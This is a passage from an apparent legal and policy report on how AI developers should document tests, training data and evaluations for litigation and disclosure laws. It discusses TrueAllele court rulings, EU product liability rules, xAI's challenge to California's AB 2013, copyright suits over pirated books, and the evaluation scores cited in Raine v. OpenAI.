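| Computing power | Run thousands of long conversations instead of a few dozen |
| Infrastructure | Use the developer's own tools to repeat its tests under the same conditions |

An expert doesn't always need all seven kinds of access, because one can partly replace another. A developer that fears a leak could offer test results, design records and supervised testing instead of handing over its model. Good documentation therefore gives the developer something to offer when negotiating access.

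Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. The judge first compares what each side has, and refuses the request if the claimant could already prove the claim or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has. The second part sets a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

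The benefit is what it would cost the claimant to get equivalent access another way, and the risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the third part, the developer may offer an alternative that is equally useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a benefit-to-risk ratio. It may even accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

In the drug-dose case, the baseline might be permission to question the old version of the chatbot. If this has a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $20,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 5. Test logs with a benefit of $400,000 and a risk of $50,000 have a ratio of 8, which is above the baseline, so the user gets them. Access to the model itself might have a benefit of $50 million, the cost of recreating it. If the developer claims a 20% chance of a leak that would cost it $1 billion, the risk is $200 million and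 the ratio is 0.25, which is below the baseline.

The test's result depends heavily on the estimated chance of a leak, which is a guess that the developer is best placed to make. In the example, a 0.2% chance makes the ratio for the model 25, and the request passes. The cost of recreating a model is also a poor guide to whether the model would help this user prove anything. The test is probably more useful as a list of questions for a judge than as a calculation.

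### Two rulings on DNA software

The clearest evidence on how documentation affects access comes from cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It estimates how many times more probable the DNA data would be if a suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person had. Defendants have often asked for the source code, which the developer, Cybergenetics, keeps secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

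The California Court of Appeal decided *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, usually called *Chubbs*, in 2015. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory calculated that his DNA profile would occur in about 1 in 10,000 African Americans. Cybergenetics, using its TrueAllele software, reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The two figures measure different things, but the defence wanted the code to find out how TrueAllele had calculated such a large number.

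The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused. The appeal court overturned the order. Under California law, a party seeking a trade secret must show specifically that it is relevant and necessary. The defence already had manuals, published articles and the case file, and Cybergenetics had offered to run extra tests. The judges thought that the articles, the patents and the defence's evident understanding of the method "undercut" the need for the code.

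A general description of a program can't establish that the code follows it, and it leaves programmers many choices to make. Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) compare nine methods on the Chubbs data. All the results favoured the prosecution, but they ranged from about 10,000 to 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

New Jersey's appeal court ruled the other way in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which TrueAllele had linked the defendant to a gun and a ski mask. The state relied on 36 validation studies, all by Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Mark Perlin, Cybergenetics' co-founder and the state's expert witness, was an author of six of those. None of the studies had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Courts elsewhere had accepted the program largely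 because of Perlin's testimony and these studies, and later courts had cited those earlier rulings, creating what the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards".

The judges were also influenced by FST, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge unsealed its code at the request of ProPublica, the newsroom that had tested COMPAS. Reviewers found an undocumented step that dropped some DNA data when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Earlier validation studies had missed it. The court's other example, a rival program called STRmix, is weaker. The judges acknowledged that testing had revealed STRmix's errors before anyone reviewed the code, and STRmix (2021) complained that some of the briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly.

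The court ordered access under a protective order because the defence had given good reasons, asked for specific records and shown that such an order could protect the company. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection, but only under video surveillance, with notes taken by hand and an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years. The judges counted that estimate against the company, since nobody could review that much code with pen and paper.

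A civil claimant can't fully rely on *Pickett*, because the court stressed that the defendant's liberty was at stake. Lawyers in California generally can't cite *Chubbs*, because it is an unpublished opinion. The three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code are among the more recent to rule, so courts may be becoming more willing to order it.

*Chubbs* gives developers a reason to publish detailed descriptions of their methods, since a judge may decide that an opponent needs nothing more. But someone has to check the description against the code, because reviewers found that FST did not use the method described in testimony and articles. Defendants now cite that mismatch when they seek access to other programs.

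*Pickett* is a reason to let outsiders test the system. A developer that lists its validation studies should name the authors, their ties to the company and the version they tested, and say whether anyone checked that the code implements the method. Judging by the ruling, experts will also request test records, design documents, bug reports, change logs and the program's requirements along with the code. Developers should keep these organized and labeled with version numbers, because an expert who can't match a test to a version can easily criticize the testing.

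### Testing software against the case at hand

Even independent studies usually report a program's average performance, which may be little help to someone with an unusual case. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that defence teams search for failures among cases that resemble their own, using techniques from research on how machine learning systems fail. In the drug-dose case, an expert might vary the patient's age, the drug and the length of the conversation, and find that the chatbot does much worse on liquid medicines for children than its 98% average.

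This approach doesn't require the source code, but the expert has to be able to run the program many times. In *Chubbs*, Cybergenetics would not give the defence a working copy, which cost $60,000. A determined search will find failures in almost any program, so the expert should define which cases count as similar before starting, and report how many of them the program got right. A developer can prepare by running the same kind of search and publishing the conditions under which its model does worst.

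### Europe's new product liability rules

Courts in much of Europe have traditionally had less power than American ones to order a company to hand over records. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes this for people harmed by defective products. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until then to write it into national law, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, but not for copyright infringement or discrimination.

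Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so sending millions of lines of raw logs may not be enough.

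If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Suppose a user in France presents a record of the conversation and a doctor's report, and the developer ignores an order to produce its tests of long conversations. The user no longer has to prove that the chatbot was defective, but still has to prove that the wrong dose caused the illness. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, though this will be difficult without producing the tests.

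Another presumption helps claimants even when the defendant cooperates. The law firm CMS explains that the EU eased the burden of proof partly because defects in complex products such as software are hard to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The presumption for withholding evidence doesn't require proof of bad intent, unlike the harshest US penalties for lost records. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so courts will have to decide what happens when a developer has deleted its test logs or never ran the test. Having no records would be a poor defence, because the developer would have nothing to rebut a presumption based on complexity.

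### Sorting records into three levels

Developers can prepare for these disputes by deciding in advance whether each type of record will be public, available under confidentiality, or internal. Confidential access is for outsiders, such as auditors, researchers and opposing experts, who accept conditions. Internal records stay inside the company unless a court or regulator orders otherwise, and marking a record "internal" does not protect it from discovery.

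1. List each type of record, with the model version, the date and the person responsible for it.
2. Publish whatever the law requires.
3. Check whether any public statement depends on the record. If one does, make the record available at least under confidentiality, so that an outsider can verify the statement.
4. Write down the specific harm that wider access would cause. "Commercially sensitive" is too vague, whereas "contains prompts that still defeat our safeguards" is a reason. If nobody can name a harm, publish the record.
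5. Consider whether a summary, sample or redacted copy would avoid the harm, and give that version wider access.
6. Review the levels at each release. When a litigation hold begins, stop deleting relevant records at every level.

The table gives the main arguments for and against each level, with a suggested level under each type of record.

| Record | Public | Under confidentiality | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
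| Test results and definitions (public) | Readers can check claims, but opponents can quote bad results | Attackers don't learn of weaknesses, but the public can't judge the developer's summary | Staff can finish checking early results, but a favourable published figure may become a half-truth |
| Test questions and logs (under confidentiality) | Anyone can repeat the test, but future models may learn the answers | Experts can recalculate results, but someone has to manage access | It costs little, but outsiders have to trust the published figures |
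| Known faults and change logs (public summary, with the full version under confidentiality) | Users get a warning, but plaintiffs get proof of knowledge | Experts can match faults to versions, but users may miss a danger | Unfixed security faults stay hidden, but so do faults that users need to know about |
| Source code and the model (internal, with supervised testing) | Anyone can examine them, but competitors and attackers can copy them | Experts can find errors that tests miss, but a leak could be costly | The risk of a leak is lowest, but a judge may order access on worse terms |
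| Users' conversations (internal, with anonymised samples under confidentiality) | Researchers can study real use, but users lose their privacy | Experts can estimate real error rates, but anonymisation can fail | Users have the most privacy, but nobody outside can check how often harm occurs |
| Drafts and staff discussions (internal) | Readers see how the developer made decisions, but staff may stop writing frankly | An auditor can check who knew what, but may take a passing remark too seriously | Staff can disagree openly, but a leaked message may appear without its context |

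Known faults are probably the hardest material to classify as public or confidential, because a public list is an admission. But users who have read about a fault may avoid it, so developers should publish faults that could hurt users, even if they haven't fixed them. If the details would help attackers, the developer can describe the danger and keep the method of attack confidential.

Confidential access is of little use if its conditions keep experts from doing real work, as they did in *Pickett*. Reasonable terms would let experts run the software, take electronic notes and consult colleagues who accept the same conditions, and would exclude people who work for competitors. New Jersey's Appellate Division pointed to a model order for patent cases in northern California that lets experts print parts of the source code and sets no automatic fine. A developer that already offers researchers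 similar terms can show a judge that those terms work, which should help it argue against a broader order.

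## Documenting training data

California and the EU require developers to publish some information about their training data. Copyright holders read these disclosures closely, but they usually have to show that a developer copied a particular book, song or photograph, and most disclosures are too general to reveal that. Copyright holders have found more evidence in court-ordered records and in datasets that anyone could download.

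### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The statute (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*) introduces the required contents with "including, but not limited to", so a developer can't be sure that covering the 12 listed topics is enough. The law also seems to apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is now using against OpenAI.

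The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the EU's standard form. The table compares this form with California's 12 topics.

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets (1) | Names of large public datasets, names of crawlers, and the most relevant websites crawled |
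| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's purpose (2) | Purpose of each crawler |
| Amount and type | Number of data points, in ranges if necessary (3), and their types (4) | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video |
| Rights | Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material (5), and whether the developer bought or licensed them (6) | Whether rightsholders licensed any data, and how the developer respects opt-outs |
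| People's data | Whether the data include personal information (7) or aggregate consumer information (8) | Whether the developer trained on its users' data, and from which products |
| Processing | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data (9) | Measures to remove illegal content |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data (10) and first used them (11) | Latest date of collection, and the period of crawling |
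| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any (12) | Which AI models produced them |

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. The EU template is more demanding about crawled pages. Large companies are supposed to list the top 10% of domains they crawled, measured by amount of content. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about what this requirement covers.

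Neither document lets an author look up a book. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the EU's AI Office can check whether a company filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the data. Rightsholders still have to prove that in national courts.

### What the largest developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words, covers all the company's systems together and names no dataset. On copyright, OpenAI says only that it uses data that "may be protected", which would be true of almost any large collection of text. Goodwin found that Anthropic's California summary names no specific datasets either. xAI's summary mentions broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

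OpenAI gives much more detail in the EU form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages, and reveals that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and on text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's huge public archive of web pages. It also names three earlier OpenAI models that produced synthetic data. But several answers would give an adversarial reader something to work with:

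- Under the most relevant domains crawled, OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as "region-specific portals", and no actual domains.
- Asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, it ticks "Other" instead of yes or no, and describes "broad partnerships". In December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer had told California legislators about its contract with the Associated Press, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports.
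- For the latest date of collection, it states that the developer gathered "some data" no later than 6 August 2026. This sets no limit on the rest.
- It describes its crawler as "designed to respect" robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. That is a claim about design, and a site owner with server logs may have evidence about what the crawler actually did.

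The dates are the biggest problem. In its California summary, OpenAI says it started collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. In its EU summary, it says the crawling ran from March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI didn't exist in March 2013, and it released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so it must have used some datasets before 2021. There are probably innocent explanations. The 2013 date may come from older pages that someone else had archived, and the 2021 date may refer only to the systems AB 2013 covers, which are those released since 2022. Still, a lawyer could ask an OpenAI witness which summary is right. OpenAI could have prevented this by adding a clause to explain each date.

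The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for EU summaries and grades them. The grades below come from its *GPAI Training Transparency*, as do the counts of models that the lab thinks require a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Pleias, a small French developer, is included for comparison.

| Developer | Model graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
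|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ | 0 |

Google's total may be too high because its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. Readers also can't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family.

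### How the researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They reviewed research on what makes technical documents good and chose six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which measures whether someone could use the summary to enforce their rights. The researchers then wrote 242 specific checks, 46 of which concern scraped and crawled data.

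In what they call an exhaustive search, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 days after it began. In the meantime, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google offered very brief passages in their model cards.

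The large developers published their training data summaries shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI dated its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 29 July and 30 July, respectively. The researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August and have now found 80. This suggests that the threat of fines led developers to publish summaries but did less to improve their contents. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

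No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so a site owner who knew the version could look up which of their pages it contained. The AI Accountability Lab also criticised phrases such as "may use" in descriptions of filtering, because readers can't tell whether the company filtered anything. None of the summaries mentioned the datasets at issue in current lawsuits.

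The researchers who gave these grades can judge whether a summary is clear and complete, but they mostly can't check whether it is true. They also want more disclosure, and one of the paper's authors works at Mozilla, which campaigns for openness. The developers with the best grades, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, train mainly on open data, so they had less to lose by describing it. Their summaries show that the form can be filled in well, but not that a company with disputed data could do so without harming itself.

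### Why a complete summary may still be untestable

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers make three mistakes about training data: they require information that doesn't match their goals, don't check whether it is accurate, and assume that publishing it will change what companies do.

To explain the mismatch, they distinguish descriptions of data from access to it. A description can cover what a dataset contains or how the developer got it. Access has three degrees: being able to ask whether a particular document is in the data (membership access), see part of the data, or see all of it. AB 2013 requires only descriptions. A novelist who wants to know whether a model trained on her book needs membership access, because even a detailed description of "publicly available data" won't tell her. OpenAI's lawyer, speaking to California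 legislators, opposed a proposal to give copyright holders this kind of answer.

Outsiders also can't easily find out what a model was trained on by questioning it. Shen and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised a passage without ever reproducing it. Researchers can test whether a model seems to have trained on a document they already have, but this does little to help them discover documents they don't know to look for. For some claims, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, the model's answers provide no evidence. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from workers or data vendors who know that a description is wrong.

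Developers should cite records they don't control when they describe their training data, such as a dated public archive, a vendor's invoice or a website's server logs. Without such records, readers can't check whether the description is true.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025 to stop him from enforcing AB 2013, and posted its own brief summary of its training data the next day. In the suit, xAI argued that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, forces the company to speak, and is too vague.

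xAI argued that its choice of sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, valuable because competitors don't know them. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI called the disclosure requirements "per se takings". The company later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

The argument about speech depends on which test judges apply. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to commercial speech such as advertising, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that goes no further than necessary. A more lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures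 about a product. xAI also objected that the state favours some subjects over others by exempting military and security models. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument weak because the exemptions depend on a model's purpose, not on anyone's opinions.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written about AI companies in general and had never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Its complaint acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but xAI needed to show that it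 was likely to win. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, which made it hard to argue that the word was too vague.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied that the law requires "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Two groups filed briefs supporting the state on 22 July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), written with 28 scholars and organisations, compares the summaries to lists of ingredients and asks the court to use the *Zauderer* test. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech organisation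 also supports a relaxed test, arguing that the public needs accurate information about AI systems.

The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. Developers must comply with the law in the meantime. The judges are considering only whether to block it temporarily, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for xAI based on strict scrutiny could endanger almost any disclosure law.

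Each side's best argument weakens its other arguments. California says the summaries are too general to reveal secrets, but that generality also makes them less helpful to consumers. xAI says consumers couldn't use the information but competitors could learn a great deal from it. Both claims could be true, because competitors are experts, but xAI would need specific facts to prove this. A developer that wants to keep a dataset secret should record what is unusual about it and what a competitor could do with the information, since a judge is likely to ask.

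### What copyright plaintiffs and reporters found

Lawyers and reporters have learned about training data mainly from brief mentions in published papers. Meta listed a dataset called Books3 among the training sources in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model. Anyone could download Books3, so Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* could extract the book identifiers, and he found more than 170,000 titles, most of them still under copyright. In July 2023, authors including Richard Kadrey cited Meta's paper when they sued the company.

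OpenAI had been less specific in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, which mentioned "two internet-based books corpora" called Books1 and Books2 and gave their sizes. Authors sued, arguing that only "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated books, could have supplied so much text. The vague label didn't protect OpenAI, because the sizes were enough for the plaintiffs to infer the worst explanation. Court records later confirmed that much of the material came from one such website, Library Genesis.

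In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, how Anthropic acquired its training data mattered as much as what the data contained. Three authors initially sued over Books3, and discovery revealed much bigger collections. According to Judge William Alsup's order of June 2025, Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis and two million from another pirate site. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. But the ruling did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated copies. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. The statement "We trained on books" would not distinguish the purchased copies from the pirated ones.

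In Kadrey's case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, two days after Alsup's order, because the authors had not provided enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. The ruling left open a claim that Meta had also distributed pirated files while downloading them. The authors later asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Earlier, the judge had refused Meta's request to keep some internal messages sealed, concluding that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity. In one message, an employee worried that news coverage of Meta's use of pirated data could weaken the company's position with regulators.

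A list can also be too short to believe. In a lawsuit over magazines, Meta disclosed that it had trained on only nine issues, published over 17 years. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a judge found this "rather fanciful". Nine might be correct if Meta had searched for only a few titles or if its files were poorly labeled, but a judge can't tell unless the company explains how it compiled the list.

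OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, and its reason for deleting them later came into dispute. It first told the authors' lawyers that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, then argued that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ruled that OpenAI couldn't offer a reason and then claim that it was confidential, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal. If OpenAI had recorded the business reason, the date and the approver at the time, it would have had a consistent answer, although an honest record might have been just as useful to the authors.

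The same judge also ruled on ChatGPT's chat logs, which *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted so they could see how often it reproduced their articles. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. But the other conversations were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Many users would not have expected lawyers to read their conversations, even anonymised ones, and a company that saves chats for training should consider this when it decides how long to keep them.

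### An entry that an outsider can test

These cases show which facts a training data record needs. The developer of the hypothetical drug-dose chatbot might have described its training data as "publicly available information from the internet", which covers licensed articles, pirated textbooks and personal blogs. The table replaces that description with an entry that different outsiders could check.

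| Field | Entry | Who could test it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Source | English pages from Common Crawl's June 2025 snapshot (CC-MAIN-2025-26), and pages from 212 medical websites, listed in the attached file | Website owners can search the snapshot's public index and our list |
| Date and means of acquisition | We downloaded the snapshot on 14 July 2025. Our crawler, DoseBot, visited the 212 websites from 1 to 30 September 2025. It did not log in to any website. | Website owners can compare the dates and the crawler's name with their server logs |
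| Licence or legal basis | We had licences for 37 of the 212 websites. For everything else, we relied on fair use in the US and the text and data mining exception in the EU. | The 37 licensors can confirm their contracts, and other owners know which legal argument to dispute |
| Filtering | We removed duplicates and pages that our software classed as spam. This left 310 million pages. We did not filter for pirated text. | An expert can run the same software on a sample, under confidentiality |
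| Models trained | Versions 2 and 3 of the chatbot. We did not use these data for version 1. | An expert or auditor can compare this with the training logs |
| Deletion | On 12 January 2026 we deleted our copies of pages from 9 licensed websites because the licences had ended. Our head of data approved this after checking that no litigation hold applied. Versions 2 and 3 had already trained on the pages. | The 9 licensors can confirm the dates, and an auditor can inspect the list of deleted pages that we kept |
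| Unknown | We don't know how many Common Crawl pages contain books or articles that someone had copied without permission. | An expert can estimate this from a random sample of the snapshot |

The internal version should add the names of the people responsible, copies of the licences and invoices, and a list of every file with its hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Staff should fill it in when they acquire the data, because they may have left the company or forgotten why they chose a source by the time a lawyer asks.

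Most of this entry could be public. It contains some admissions, such as the lack of a filter for pirated text, but it reveals little to competitors, because many of them use Common Crawl too. Whether to publish the list of 212 websites is harder to decide. If choosing them took months of research, the developer might publish only the domains that the EU template requires and keep the full list under confidentiality, with a note explaining what it left out and why. It could still let website owners check whether their own domain is on the list. This limited form of membership access would answer the question most of them have without giving a competitor the whole list at once.

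### Whether a precise entry hands plaintiffs their case

The objection to this is that Meta named Books3 and authors used that disclosure to sue it. Later that July, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as coming from "publicly available sources". The Llama 2 paper appeared 11 days after Kadrey sued, so that lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason for the change, but other companies could easily conclude that silence is safer. The Law Society of Ireland also warns that the EU's summaries may create legal exposure for developers. For a company that knows it used pirated books, a precise public disclosure may well bring a lawsuit that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

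OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt that vagueness works for long. Once a lawsuit begins, the other side can ask for the underlying records, and a developer that can't produce them has to explain why. Delaying disclosure may also increase the risk. Copyright owners in the US have three years to sue, and most courts count from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the copying. A company that hides a source may keep that period from starting. A jury can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and evidence that staff concealed a source would help to prove wilfulness.

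A precise record can also limit a developer's liability. Anthropic could defend its purchased books separately because evidence showed which copies it had bought. In a similar case, a developer without purchase records might have to defend every book in its collection. Dates and version numbers can help by showing that a disputed dataset went into one model but not its successors.

A precise entry is still risky for a company with unlawful copies. Such a company should speak to a lawyer before it publishes or deletes anything, because deletion could destroy evidence and a vague summary could be a half-truth. It might be able to negotiate licences before publishing the entry, but it should keep the internal record complete in the meantime. Most developers are in a less serious position, with a mixture of licensed data, crawled pages whose legal status is uncertain, and old files that nobody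 can trace. They have more to gain from listing these separately, because an unexplained file can make a plaintiff suspicious of the whole collection.

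## Documenting evaluations

Copyright holders want to know what went into a model, but people who believe a model harmed them usually care more about how the developer tested it. A test score from a system card is easy to quote in a lawsuit but also easy to misread, because a percentage alone doesn't show how hard the test was or how many cases it covered.

### Two scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. Much of the case concerns his conversations with ChatGPT. But paragraphs 109 to 114 of the *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm Edelson PC, deal mainly with what OpenAI published about its safety tests.

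The Raines compare two scores for GPT-4o, the model their son used. Both come from the system card that OpenAI published on 7 August 2025 for a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm in tests with single messages, but 73.5% on requests for self-harm instructions in tests with several exchanges. The Raines argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations and then tested it almost entirely on isolated prompts. They infer that the company "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and actively concealed the danger.

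OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which includes GPT-4o for comparison, had reported the same scores two days earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had already given the model a perfect score of 1.0 for self-harm in both text and speech. According to the complaint, the GPT-5 card was the first to suggest that the older test used single messages. If so, a reader of the 2024 card could easily have assumed that the perfect score applied to ordinary conversations.

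In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for the drop. Its recent models had almost stopped failing the older test, so the test no longer showed whether they were getting safer. The company wrote a harder one, with many turns and less straightforward requests, and expected lower scores. Because OpenAI changed the length and the difficulty at the same time, nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the 26.5-point drop came from longer conversations, which is the part that matters most to the Raines' argument. To find out, OpenAI would have to make the same requests twice, once in a single message and once at the end of a long conversation.

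The 73.5% also doesn't mean GPT-4o gave unsafe replies in a quarter of similar conversations with real users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built new tests in this series around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. An adversarial reader could contrast this with the gpt-oss card, where OpenAI describes the test conversations as "more representative of production data". Both statements can be true, because test conversations can resemble real ones in form but include a much higher share of difficult cases. It would have been better to put both points in one sentence.

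Two labelling details would also matter to an expert witness. The Raines describe the scores as success rates for "identifying" self-harm requests, but OpenAI's metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of the model's outputs that did not break the relevant policy. A chatbot could miss a crisis and still pass by giving a bland reply. The gpt-oss card also names GPT-4o without a version, although OpenAI updated the model several times. The Raines' expert will need to know whether OpenAI tested the version their son used.

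The claim of concealment depends mainly on dates. OpenAI published the lower score itself, three weeks before the Raines sued. On the day they sued, it acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. The Raines say that the lawsuit forced this admission, but the timing can't prove it. What OpenAI knew before their son's death in April 2025 is more important. OpenAI introduced the harder test with ChatGPT agent, released that July, so the 73.5% score may not have existed in April. But OpenAI wrote in its post that it had learned of the weakness "over time", without saying when, so a plaintiff can propose an early date.

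OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with similar ones over the Raines' opposition (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen of these lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more in October. The litigation was still pending on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). Lawyers for dozens of families may therefore study the same tables, and they could quote a poorly labelled score in all of their cases.

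### An error rate without a unit

An earlier case concerned the definition of a metric. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled in 2024.

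The two limits are the same number, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000. A hospital can't tell from them whether a critical error is worse than a severe one, or what the errors are counted against. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. A limit per summary would allow fewer than 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, while a limit per word would allow almost 27,000 if a typical summary has 500 words.

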